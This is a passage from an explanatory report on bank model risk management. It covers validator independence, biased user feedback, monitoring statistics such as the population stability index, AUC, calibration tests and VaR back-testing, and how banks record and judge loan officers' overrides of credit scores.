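| Competence | Reviewers have the skills for this type of model and know the business that uses it | Reports repeat the developers' documents, or examiners find critical errors that reviewers missed | Résumés, contracts with outside reviewers, tests that the reviewers designed themselves |
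| Influence | Reviewers can escalate their findings, and senior managers act on them | Findings stay open past their deadlines, or failed models stay in use | Cases in which a review changed a model or its use, and reasons for any failed model still running |

The 2026 guidance keeps competence and influence but replaces incentives with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". In 2011 the agencies had treated independence as a means of getting the incentives right. Independence is a narrower idea, because a reviewer in a separate department can still have good reasons to pass a model quickly. The reviewer may hope for a better-paid job in lending, or may work for a manager whose bonus depends on finishing a certain number of reviews each quarter.

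Competence requires knowledge of both statistics and lending, which one person rarely has. A statistician might have accepted the 30 points for home ownership because they fitted the data. An experienced loan officer would know that borrowers in trouble draw on the value of their houses, but probably couldn't rerun the model on another lender's loans. A bank may need to pair the two, or give the statistician time to learn how the lending department works.

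The agencies test influence by asking whether validation has changed models or their use. Evidence of such changes is the most useful of the three kinds, because a bank can't easily produce it by redrawing an organisation chart. Suppose a bank shows an examiner 40 reviews from the past year, containing 120 findings. If 110 of the findings are requests for better documentation, and none of the other ten led to a new formula, cut-off or limit on use, the reviewers probably have little influence.

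The record still needs careful reading. A bank with good developers will have fewer changes to show, and developers sometimes fix a problem as soon as a reviewer mentions it, before it reaches a report. A bank could also pad the record with trivial changes. An examiner would learn more from following five or six disputes from start to finish than from counting changes. The most informative disputes are those where the change cost the business money, because the business had the most reason to resist them.

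### Why users are unreliable critics

The Federal Reserve and OCC valued what a model's everyday users know about the business, but distrusted their challenges for several reasons. Users may not challenge a model if it barely affects their results, or if they think changing it would be expensive or would hurt their business. They concentrate on the parts of the model that affect their own performance or pay. Their challenges are also asymmetric, because they are less likely to question a result that works in their favour.

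Suppose the loan score contains ten errors of similar size. Five make it too strict with certain groups, such as nurses who change hospitals often, and five make it too lenient with others, such as the homeowners in the lowest band. Loan officers quickly notice the strict errors because they have to turn away nurses who look like good customers. They complain, and the developers correct all five. Nobody complains about the lenient errors, which help the officers meet their lending targets. The ten errors had roughly cancelled out, so the score is now too lenient overall, even though each correction was right.

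A bank that relies on complaints will therefore tend to push its models towards the answers its business lines prefer. Good results make this worse, since users may conclude that the model carries little risk. In the example, rising house prices would hide the lenient treatment of homeowners for years.

In 2011, the agencies advised banks to consider the motives behind users' comments and to seek criticism from people outside the business line as well. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies dropped the warning about users' bias in 2026. A bank can correct for some of the bias by asking loan officers directly which approvals surprised them, because the officers know but have no reason to volunteer it.

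### Outside reviewers and distance from the business

A bank can employ its own reviewers, hire an outside firm, or do both. Outside reviewers may have expertise the bank lacks, and they don't have to worry about offending colleagues in the lending department. But they cost more and need time to learn the bank's data. They may also want to be hired again, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Because that incentive is stronger when the department that owns the model chooses the firm and pays its fee, risk management should hire the firm instead.

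A bank that hires outside reviewers still needs staff who can judge the quality of their work. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a written scope for any outside work and a designated person inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the results. That person also had to track the findings and make sure the bank dealt with them. In-house reviewers are usually better for models the bank uses widely and changes often, because their knowledge of the data builds up from one review to the next. Outsiders are more useful for unusual techniques, or as an occasional check on the in-house team.

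It is harder to decide how separate reviewers should be from the business. Separation strengthens their incentives to challenge models, but reviewers who never talk to loan officers may not learn that a price-comparison website has started sending the bank a new kind of applicant. The 2011 guidance called for both separation and "a significant degree of familiarity" with the business.

Reviewers can stay independent while keeping in regular contact with the business if the bank separates facts from decisions. They can talk to developers and loan officers as often as they like about how the model works and who is applying. The reviewers alone should decide the scope of the review, the severity of each finding and the final grade, and they should keep a written record of any changes that the business requests to a draft. These rules don't fully protect their independence, because people who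 talk every week become reluctant to embarrass each other. Moving reviewers to different models every few years would help, although the bank would lose some of their accumulated knowledge with each move.

### The paperwork objection

Critics of model risk management complain that review turns into paperwork. They say reviewers fill in templates and developers write long documents to satisfy them, while the assumptions that could hurt the bank go unexamined. The supervisors' own publications offer some support for this complaint. The OCC's 2021 handbook devoted about 50 pages to examination procedures and questionnaires alone, more than twice the length of the guidance it explained. The needless yearly validations at small banks also support the complaint.

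The handbook also contains signs of backlogs. It suggests that reports on model risk count the models that have overdue validations, are in use without any validation, or are running on provisional approval. The OCC probably wouldn't have suggested these categories if few models fell into them. But neither the handbook nor the FDIC's module gives the number of models, reviewers or late reviews at banks, so neither shows how serious the backlogs were.

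A backlog could turn review into paperwork. Suppose a bank has 300 models and 12 validators, each of whom works 44 weeks a year, and a full validation takes one person eight weeks. The team's 528 working weeks would be enough for 66 full validations a year. To validate every model fully each year, the bank would need about 55 validators. If it insisted on yearly validation without hiring anyone, each model would get less than nine working days. In that time, a reviewer can check that the documents are complete, but probably can't track down a defunct lender's loan records and test the score on them.

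Ranking models by materiality makes the workload manageable. Suppose the bank fully validates its 40 most important models every two years and the next 110 every four years, and gives the remaining 150 a one-day check each year. That takes about 410 weeks of work a year and leaves nearly 120 for new models and follow-up. The objection is therefore strong against fully validating every model every year, but much weaker against review in general.

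Documentation matters because developers leave, and without it their successors cannot tell why ownership is worth 30 points or what would make that figure wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledged that documenting a model takes time and that people who know the model well may not see the point, so they asked banks to provide incentives for doing it properly. Internal auditors can also follow up on findings that are written down.

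The difficulty is how supervisors and banks measure quality. In 2011 the agencies suggested judging a validation by the extent and clarity of its documents, the issues that objective parties identified, and what management did about them. Documents are by far the easiest of these to check, so a busy examiner or auditor will tend to start there and may go no further. In its covering letter that year, the Federal Reserve left out documents and mentioned only critical review by knowledgeable people and the action taken on the issues they raised. That is the better standard, because under it a two-page review of the loan score that identified the house-price assumption and got the cut-off changed would be worth more than a complete file that missed the assumption.

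## Monitoring a model for changed conditions

A review before launch can reveal that the personal-loan score depends on rising house prices, but the bank needs ongoing monitoring to notice when prices fall. A monitoring plan sets out what the bank will measure, how often, what result will trigger action, and who will be told. The bank should set the plan before it starts using the model, because a lending department that is making money can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

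Under European guidelines on risk estimates, reproduced by Better Regulation, banks should choose their metrics, thresholds and significance levels in advance. The 2026 US guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" but gives no figures. A plan for the personal-loan score might look like this.

| Check | What the bank measures | How often | Trigger | Who is told |
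|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Blank or impossible answers, changes to the code | Daily | Blank answers double within a week | Developers and validator |
| Applicants | Share of approved loans in each score band | Monthly | Any band moves by more than 5 percentage points | Validator |
| Early arrears | Loans with a missed payment by month three | Monthly | 50% above the rate among the loans used to build the score | Validator and head of lending |
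| Ranking | How well the score separates defaulters from other borrowers | Quarterly | A fall larger than chance would explain | Validator |
| Calibration | Actual and forecast defaults in each band | Quarterly, on the past four quarters of completed loans | Default rate above 7% in the lowest approved band | Model risk committee |
| Known assumptions | House-price index | Quarterly | Two consecutive quarterly falls | Risk staff, who raise the cut-off for homeowners |

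The 7% trigger lies between the 6% that the score forecasts for the lowest approved band and the 7.7% at which the bank stops making money. The validator is told about almost every breach because the lending department has a reason to delay in the hope that results improve. The OCC's 2021 handbook told examiners to look for a process that escalates serious breaches to more senior people, with reports to the board when needed. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require large euro-area banks to give their supervisor validation results for all their approved internal models of credit, market and counterparty risk.

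### Data checks

The earliest signals come from the application data, because a bank can check each application on the day it arrives. Suppose the price-comparison website redesigns its form and stops asking how long applicants have been in their jobs. The bank's system reads the blank as zero years, so good applicants lose points and some fall below the cut-off. A daily count of blank answers would reveal the fault within a day or two. Without it, the bank might not notice until the monthly report on scores, and might then conclude that its applicants had become riskier. Validators need to rule out a data fault before they interpret any other signal.

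The same checks cover the model's code. The OCC's handbook, following the 2011 guidance, called for controls that allow only approved people to alter the code and that log every change. The log is the first place to look when scores shift suddenly.

### The population stability index

If the data are sound, the bank next checks whether it is lending to the same kinds of people as before. The OCC (2006) noted in workshop slides on scoring models that banks "cannot wait for backtesting results" and recommended first comparing the distribution of current scores with the one in the development sample. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each score band, let e be the share of borrowers when the bank built the model and a the share now. The index is the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e), where ln is the natural logarithm.

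In the example below, each of five bands held 20% of borrowers when the bank built the score. Borrowers have since moved towards the lower bands.

| Score band | Old share (e) | New share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
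| Highest | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.135 |

No band can reduce the total, since a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. The logarithm measures proportional change, so the highest band, which has halved, contributes more than the lowest, which has grown by half. The index doesn't show direction, so a validator has to look at the bands themselves to see whether the borrowers have become safer or riskier. If the shares had moved the other way, to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, the borrowers would be safer than before and the index would still be 0.135.

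The index can't be calculated when a band is empty, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. One common fix is to leave empty bands out of the sum, but then a band that falls from 20% to nothing adds zero to the index, even though a fall to 0.1% would add more than 1. Researchers have proposed more robust versions, including one that Haas and Sibbald describe in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* and released as free-standing software.

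The more serious limitation is that the index uses only scores. If the same sorts of people apply but default more often, every a still equals its e, so every logarithm is zero and the index stays at zero. In the three-band example from the start of this account, the index is 0.55 for the change in applicants and zero for the change in behaviour.

### Where the thresholds come from

Banks customarily treat an index below 0.10 as a sign of stability, investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model if it is above 0.25. An index of 0.135 therefore calls for an investigation. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name of the index and the thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who offered the figures in an example without deriving them from a statistical test. *Statistical Properties of Population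 Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) similarly criticizes banks for using the thresholds without regard to how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

The main objection is that the thresholds are the same however many borrowers the bank has. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of borrowers approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard statistical curve, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With 40 borrowers, the example is a change from five groups of eight to groups of 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4. Chance would produce an index of at least 0.135 roughly a quarter of the time. With 10,000 borrowers, chance would produce an index above 0.0013 only about 1% of the time, so an index of 0.135 leaves no doubt that the borrowers have changed.

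Potgieter and colleagues ran a million simulations for each of several cases. With 50 borrowers in ten bands and no real change, the index reached 0.25, the level that calls for rebuilding the model, in 24% of simulations. With 500 borrowers and a moderate real change, it almost never reached that level. The false alarms in small samples are a clear fault. The result for larger samples is less of a problem, because the simulated change had a true index of 0.1. The customary scale treats that value as borderline for an investigation, so the index should stay below 0.25.

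One of their examples, a South African financial company's portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, is a stronger case against the thresholds. Each of its 20 bands should have held 500 borrowers, but two had fallen to 150 and 170. The index was only 0.106, barely enough to prompt an investigation, because a large change in one or two of many bands has a limited effect on the total.

As a replacement, Potgieter and colleagues propose adding up (a − e)²/e over the bands and comparing the result with limits that depend on the number of borrowers and bands. The bank first chooses a tolerance, which is the largest change in any band's share that it will accept. It can keep using the model if the result is green, but should monitor it more closely if the result is amber and rebuild it if the result is red.

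However, the recommended way of setting the tolerance brings back part of the problem, because it ties the tolerance to sampling error, which shrinks as the portfolio grows. For the portfolio of 10,000, the tolerance was about 15 borrowers in a band of 500. Another set of results from that portfolio, with between 440 and 572 borrowers in each band, came out red, although few banks would want to rebuild a model over a stability index of only 0.0045.

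A bank could instead base the tolerance on its finances, using another result from the paper. If no band's share moves by more than the tolerance, the forecast default rate for the whole portfolio cannot change by more than the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the bands' PDs. The personal-loan score's bands have PDs of 1%, 3% and 6%, which sum to 10%. A bank that wants to know when its forecast default rate might have moved by half a percentage point would therefore set the tolerance at 5 percentage points, as in the monitoring plan above. A lending manager can understand and dispute the reason for this tolerance. A small portfolio would also need a statistical test, since chance alone can move a band's share by 5 points.

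*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) compares several tests for credit scorecards. But no test of the score distribution can detect a change that leaves that distribution unchanged.

### Early arrears and ranking power

Early arrears give the first direct evidence of changed behaviour. The OCC's handbook describes early-warning analysis as comparing new loans with the development loans at the same age. If 2% of the development loans had a missed payment by month three, the bank would expect 50 such loans among the 2,500 it made from January to March, and it can count them by the end of June. If it finds 75, the excess is about 3.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of a chance variation), provided that borrowers miss payments independently. Some borrowers catch up, so early arrears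 can show that something has changed without showing how many loans will default.

Once there are enough defaults, or enough arrears to stand in for them, the bank can test whether the score still ranks borrowers correctly. A standard measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a lower score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Some banks report the accuracy ratio, which is twice the AUC, minus 1.

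In its 2005 *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, recommended these two measures over several rivals because their margins of error are easy to calculate. The margin depends mostly on the number of defaults. In an ordinary year, the personal-loan score has 260 defaults and an AUC of 0.69, which chance would typically move by about 0.015. With only 26 defaults, chance would typically move it by nearly 0.05. The committee also found no sensible general minimum for either measure, because both depend on the make-up of the portfolio.

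That dependence makes a fall in ranking power hard to interpret. The table applies three measures to the earlier example of 10,000 loans.

| Measure | Ordinary year | Different applicants | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index, compared with the ordinary year | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Forecast and actual defaults | 260 and 260 | 410 and 410 | 260 and 410 |

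The AUC falls further when only the applicants have changed, although every PD is still right, because half the borrowers are now in the lowest approved band and the score cannot distinguish between people in the same band. A manager who rebuilt the score in response would be changing a model whose forecasts were accurate. In the other case the forecasts are wrong, but the AUC falls only to 0.66, a drop small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Only comparing forecast defaults with actual defaults clearly separates the two cases.

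### Calibration and the bad-year problem

A calibration test checks whether the number of defaults matches the forecast. For example, a bank with 5,000 loans at a PD of 2% expects 100 defaults but might see 130. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 9.9. The extra 30 defaults are about 3 standard deviations, and a correct model would produce 130 or more defaults only about 0.2% of the time. This is the binomial test, the most common check on PDs. The Jeffreys test, a common alternative, combines the observed defaults with a nearly neutral starting assumption to estimate the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the PD. It also gives about 0.2% here.

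But borrowers do not default independently. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many get into trouble together, which raises the default rate for the whole portfolio. Suppose the rate averages 2% but typically varies by half a percentage point from year to year, or 25 defaults on 5,000 loans. Combining this with the variation from independent defaults gives a standard deviation of the square root of 98 + 625, or about 26.9. The same 30 extra defaults are then about 1.1 standard deviations, and a correct model would do at least this badly in about 13% of years.

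A larger portfolio barely helps, because a bad year affects all the loans and adding more doesn't average it out. With 50,000 loans and 1,300 defaults against 1,000 expected, the excess is more than 9 standard deviations if defaults are independent, but still only about 1.2 if the default rate varies from year to year.

More years of data help, but bad years tend to follow bad years, which weakens the evidence. Five years in a row with a default rate of 2.6%, or 1.3 times the forecast, would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the forecast if each year were independent of the last. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, the figure drops to about 1.7, and the excess could still plausibly be due to chance.

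The choice between the two tests is a trade-off between false alarms and missed increases in the default rate. At the 5% significance level, the simple binomial test is meant to flag a correct model only 5% of the time, but with yearly variation of half a percentage point it will do so in about 27% of years. Allowing for the variation brings false alarms down to 5%. However, if the long-run default rate has risen to 2.6%, the corrected test will flag the model in only about three years out of ten. In 2005 the Basel Committee concluded that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration" were available and doubted that one could ever be developed, because defaults are correlated.

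Recent research has reduced the false alarms without removing this trade-off. In *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026) corrected the binomial test for dependence between borrowers in the same year and between one year and the next. They applied it to banks' PDs for loans to small and medium-sized businesses, using data that the European Banking Authority (EBA) collected from 2017 to 2024. Under what they considered realistic assumptions about dependence, the corrected test flagged the PDs on about 3% of the lending as too low, compared with 16.7% for the uncorrected test.

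The lower figure is more believable, but it depends on those assumptions. Assuming a higher correlation makes any excess of defaults easier to attribute to chance. The study, which is a staff paper and not the EBA's official position, also tested only for PDs that were too low. On average, the banks' PDs were about 1.5 times the default rates that followed. Casellina and colleagues point out that this average can hide weak models, because one bank's caution does not protect another. At the bank level, the ratio of PD to default rate ranged from about 0.5 near the bottom to about 7 near the top.

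Casellina and colleagues also note that PDs for capital requirements are meant to be long-run averages, so a single bad year doesn't prove them wrong. But if a bank uses a PD to set a cut-off and defaults in the lowest approved band rise to 8%, it loses money on those loans whether the cause is a faulty model or a bad year. It may need to raise the cut-off now and decide later whether to rebuild the score. The monitoring plan therefore uses a financial trigger for calibration and the statistical test to help explain a breach.

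Running more tests produces more false alarms. A bank that tests 300 models every quarter at the 5% level will get about 15 false alarms each quarter even if every model is correct. If the bank has 12 validators, each would have to investigate at least one a quarter, and people who keep finding nothing wrong tend to stop looking carefully. A bank can reserve the strictest follow-up for its most important models, or require a breach to persist for two quarters before escalating it. If the alarm is real, waiting means the bank lends for another three months using a faulty model.

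### Back-testing a trading model

Trading desks learn their results every evening, so they might find a bad model much faster. Their main risk measure is value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A bank back-tests a 99% VaR by counting exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the model's figure. A correct model should have two or three exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

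The Basel Committee introduced its traffic-light version of this test in 1996. Its current *Internal models approach* puts a bank in the green zone with up to four exceptions, the amber zone (formerly yellow) with five to nine, and the red zone with ten or more. The multiplier that supervisors apply in calculating the bank's capital requirement for trading is 1.5 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone, and is 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid use of the model.

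The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these zones, on the assumption that exceptions are independent.

| Share of days on which losses really exceed VaR | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
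| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with a 2% exception rate, twice what it should be, stays green about 44% of the time. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. If the amber zone began at seven exceptions, 1.4% of correct models would leave green, but 76% of models with a 2% rate would stay there. The committee therefore rejected a single pass mark and created the amber zone between pass and fail, in which the supervisor asks for more information.

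The higher multipliers are meant to compensate for the likely shortfall in the VaR figure. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss a portfolio exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.7 increases it by nearly the same factor, about 1.13. The committee acknowledged that real markets produce more extreme losses than the normal distribution, so the correction may be too small.

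Even with daily results, detection is slow because exceptions are rare. Under the US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank must count its exceptions each quarter over the past 250 business days. Suppose a model's exception rate doubles from 1% to 2% overnight. A quarter later, the count covers about 63 days at the new rate and 187 at the old one, so the bank should expect 3.1 exceptions instead of 2.5. It would probably still be in the green zone. After a full year at the higher rate, the expected count is only five.

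The count also does not show when the exceptions occurred. Five spread over a year may be bad luck, but five within two weeks suggest that the model has failed to adjust to a more volatile market, as happened at many banks in March 2020. The 2011 US guidance recommended checking for such clusters, and the Basel rules require a bank to document an explanation for every exception.

The number of exceptions also depends on how the bank measures its losses. Fees from customers can offset trading losses and hide a weak model, while trades made during the day can cause a large loss that the model was not designed to measure. The Basel Committee therefore requires the bank to count exceptions twice, once using its actual profit or loss and once using the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. The higher count determines the zone. A day on which the bank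 cannot produce a VaR figure or a result also counts as an exception, which gives the bank a reason to keep its data in order.

Each trading desk faces a separate test that uses every day's result, not just the worst few. The test compares two figures for the desk's daily profit or loss on unchanged positions, one from its risk model and one from the bank's full pricing systems. If the model omits something that matters, such as a particular interest rate, the two figures will diverge even on quiet days. The Basel Committee sets how closely they must match over 250 days. A desk in the red zone, where the match is poorest, must calculate capital with a standard formula instead of its own model. This test can find a missing risk before it causes a large loss, but it can't show whether the model's forecast of volatility is right.

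### How soon a change shows up

How long a bank waits to detect a change depends mainly on what has changed. A data fault can show up within a day and a new type of applicant within a month, but a change in borrowers' behaviour takes far longer. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the personal-loan borrowers begin to default more often on 1 January, while applications look the same as before.

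| Date | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Data checks and score bands for January | Nothing unusual |
| End of June | Early arrears on loans from January to March | 75 loans against 50 expected |
| End of the following January | Complete results for the first January's loans | 34 defaults against 22 expected |
| End of the second year | Complete results for all the first year's loans | 410 defaults against 260 expected |

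By the end of June, the bank has made about 5,000 loans at the old cut-off. The results for January's loans come in seven months later and are about 2 standard deviations above the forecast, after allowing for ordinary yearly variation of half a percentage point. The full year's results are about 2.9 standard deviations above the forecast. A bank that waits for conclusive evidence will therefore keep lending on the wrong terms for almost two years.

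The bank can act sooner if it also watches conditions outside the model. Unemployment figures, house prices and news of layoffs are available long before defaults, and loan officers may start overriding the score more often even earlier. These signs do not prove that the score is wrong, but they can justify a temporary limit on lending in the lowest score band, which the bank can remove if arrears stay normal.

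For some models, the bank never learns the true outcome. A bank that screens payments for money laundering can investigate the ones its model flags, but it has no list of all the criminal payments it handled. The OCC's handbook describes a substitute in which people examine a sample of the payments that the model did not flag. If they find many suspicious payments, the model is missing too many. This method depends on the investigators' judgment, and they may miss the same new schemes as the model.

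Judgment is also necessary when the numbers are clear. The 75 loans with missed payments in June might reflect layoffs at the region's largest employer, or a fault in the bank's payment system that rejected valid transfers. The bank would need to raise its cut-off if the cause was layoffs, but repair its software if it was the payment system. A validator could probably find the cause by reading the 75 files and calling some of the borrowers.

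## Tracking and judging overrides

A bank can capture some of what its loan officers know about changing conditions by recording overrides, cases in which a user ignores, alters or reverses a model's output. The same records show whether staff who depart from the model get better results than they would by following it.

The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) gave the most practical US instructions on tracking and judging overrides. The OCC rescinded the bulletin in April 2026, and the new guidance doesn't mention overrides, but the bulletin's methods are simple and banks can still use them.

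### High-side and low-side overrides

In a low-side override, the bank approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and in a high-side override it refuses one who scored above it. Low-side overrides can cost the bank money through defaults. High-side overrides cost it the income from good customers, and nobody notices this loss because those customers have gone elsewhere.

Suppose 12,000 people apply for the personal loan in a year. 10,000 score at least the cut-off of 160 points, and 2,000 score less. Loan officers refuse 160 of the applicants who met the cut-off and approve 200 of those who didn't. The OCC recommended dividing each number of overrides by the number of applicants on the same side of the cut-off, which gives a high-side rate of 1.6% and a low-side rate of 10%. As a share of all applications, the 200 approvals are only 1.7%, and a manager who saw that figure might not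 realise that officers were approving one in ten applicants who scored below the cut-off.

Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off, and send everyone inside the band to an analyst. In the OCC's example, the band ran from 190 to 210. These banks commonly counted only approvals below 190 and refusals above 210 as overrides. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to use the top of the band as the cut-off when they analysed overrides, so that an approval at 200 would count as a low-side override. Otherwise a bank could lower its override rate just by widening the band. It would also learn nothing about how well its analysts judge the marginal applicants they are there to assess.

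The OCC expected each bank to set its own limit on overrides and gave no figure itself. It accepted that rates might rise for a while when a bank moved from human judgment to a score, but warned that "an excessive level of overrides negates the use of scoring models". Bankers seem to have relied on a rumoured limit of 10%. A reply in BankersOnline's *Question & Answer* confirmed that this was the "word on the street", but pointed out that the figure appeared nowhere in the examination procedures. A fixed limit is a poor guide anyway, because it treats a well-researched approval below the cut-off the same as a favour.

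### Recording the reasons

To tell these apart, the bank needs to know why each override happened. The OCC distinguished three types by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule management has set for certain applications. Informational overrides are based on something the model does not include, such as large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides are based on "gut feeling".

A useful record contains the score, that day's cut-off, the decision, the reason and the facts behind it, and the names of the officer and anyone who approved the exception. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* recommends a reason code for every override and advises lenders to eliminate vague ones such as "miscellaneous". The officer should write down the facts when making the decision, because people remember a decision differently once they know how the loan turned out.

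The OCC also recommended that banks log events that affect lending, which many did not do. If marketing starts a campaign in March aimed at new graduates, the bank can use the log to explain why officers approved more people with short job histories in April.

With these records, the bank can calculate override rates by officer, by segment (such as branch, product or source of application) and by reason. Suppose ten officers each handle 200 applicants below the cut-off and approve 20 on average. If one officer approves 35, that is about 3.5 standard deviations above the average, and a reviewer should read those files first. The officer may be chasing a lending target, or may work at a branch near a hospital, where the score penalises nurses who change employers often. If every officer at that branch makes the same exception, the fault is probably in the score.

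The records also matter for fair lending. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics, and a score that ignores them gives some protection against unequal treatment. Overrides weaken that protection by letting staff treat people with the same score differently. The OCC told its examiners to compare applicants approved through overrides with applicants from protected groups who had similar scores but were refused. If an officer approves one person with 155 points and refuses another with the same score, the bank should be able to point to a difference relevant to repayment. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* raises the same concern and adds that frequent overrides suggest that the score does not match the lender's credit policy.

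### Did the approvals below the cut-off pay off?

The bank can judge its low-side overrides once the loans have run their course. The 200 approved applicants mostly scored just below the cut-off. The model gave them an average PD of 10%, which implies 20 defaults, but only 12 occurred. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is about 4.2, so defaults were about 1.9 standard deviations below the forecast. If the forecast were right, 12 or fewer defaults would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

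The bank also earned $22,000 on these loans, whereas it would have lost $30,000 at the forecast default rate. Breaking the result down by reason shows where the gain came from.

| Reason for approval | Loans | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 60 | 6 | 5 | −$2,500 |
| Information outside the model | 90 | 9 | 2 | +$32,000 |
| Intuition | 50 | 5 | 5 | −$7,500 |
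| Total | 200 | 20 | 12 | +$22,000 |

The officers did well when they knew something specific, but no better than the model when they followed their instincts. The OCC wanted banks to phase out overrides that had not proved effective, and on this evidence the bank would start with the instinctive ones. But it should check another year's loans before it acts, because if 200 loans are divided into enough groups, one will do well by luck.

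Managers usually can't judge a single officer this way, because they would often mistake luck for good judgment. An officer who approves 20 applicants, each with a PD of 10%, should expect two defaults but will have none about 12% of the time through luck alone.

The bank also needs to check whether defaults were unusually low across the whole year. Suppose borrowers in the lowest approved band, just above the cut-off, defaulted at 4% instead of the forecast 6%. If defaults just below the cut-off were also a third lower than forecast, the model's 20 expected defaults should have been about 13, and the officers' 12 would be unremarkable. Comparing the overrides with loans with similar scores from the same months is therefore safer than comparing them with the forecast alone.

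### When overrides mean the model should change

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC treated single overrides as signs of a model's limits, and said that a model often needs revision if the rate of overrides is high or if overrides keep improving on its results. In the example, if most of the 90 informational overrides went to applicants with large savings at the bank, the developers should try adding savings to the score. Every applicant with savings would then benefit, including those whose loan officer never thought to look at their savings.

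Revising the model can't replace every override. Some information is too rare for a model to learn from, such as a signed contract for a better job that starts next month. A developer might find three such contracts among thousands of past loans, too few to determine how many points one should get, but a loan officer can see at once that the contract matters.

The Basel Committee's international capital standards let banks rate borrowers with models but require human judgment as well, so that someone considers relevant information the model leaves out. In the European Union, Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to document overrides and analyse how the overridden exposures performed.

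The US agencies treated overrides mainly as symptoms of a deficient model, while the Basel standards assume that any model will miss something. A low override rate is therefore reassuring on the US reasoning, but under the Basel approach it may mean that staff have stopped thinking about what the score leaves out. Either way, a bank needs to record the reasons for overrides and their outcomes, because only those can show whether an override corrected a flaw that the developers could fix.

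### Applicants who never got a loan

The 160 people whom officers refused despite a passing score are much harder to assess. They never borrowed from the bank, so its loan records can't show whether the officers turned away bad risks or good customers.

The missing outcomes also weaken the favourable result for the 200 approvals. Because the bank has rarely lent to people below the cut-off, the developers had few outcomes for estimating those applicants' PDs. *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, an article on BankersOnline, explains that developers have to make assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. If those assumptions are too pessimistic, the true PD of everyone just below the cut-off might be 6%. The applicants the officers approved would then be no less risky than the others in that group, and the officers' apparent skill would be the result of an error in the forecast. The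 right response would be to lower the cut-off rather than rely more on the officers.

A randomised trial can distinguish between these explanations. For the refusals, the officers would record their decisions as usual, and the bank would then lend to 80 of the 160 refused applicants, chosen at random. The choice must be random because officers would otherwise pick the applicants who worried them least. Suppose the model gives these 80 applicants an average PD of 4%. If that estimate is right, about three will default and the bank will earn roughly $19,000. If the officers are right and the true PD is 12%, about ten will default and the bank will lose roughly $22,000.

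FICO suggests a modest version of this, in which a lender with many high-side overrides approves a small portion of them to see how the loans perform. The BankersOnline article describes a bolder version, in which some high-volume lenders have briefly approved every applicant, with low credit limits for those they would normally have refused. The low limits reduce the lender's losses, but people may also find a small loan easier to repay, so the results may not hold for larger loans.

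For the low-side approvals, the bank would also lend to a random sample of applicants with similar scores whom the officers had not chosen. This trial would need more loans than the first. With 200 loans in each group, 12 defaults among the officers' picks and 20 in the random sample would be only about 1.5 standard deviations apart. The bank would have to run the trial for several years or accept a less certain answer.

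### Do lenders know more than the model?

Trials of lenders' discretion have had mixed results. In the most direct test of adding human judgment to a model, *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 trade creditors, which are suppliers that let business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a service that scored each customer with a neural network and recommended a credit limit. In late 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers an on-screen slider for adjusting the limit and told them to use their expertise and private information.

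The suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommended limits. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell by 13% more than in the control group. Nearly all the gain came from private companies without social media accounts, presumably because the model had little data on them. For public companies and private companies with social media accounts, the model did just as well without the extra discretion.

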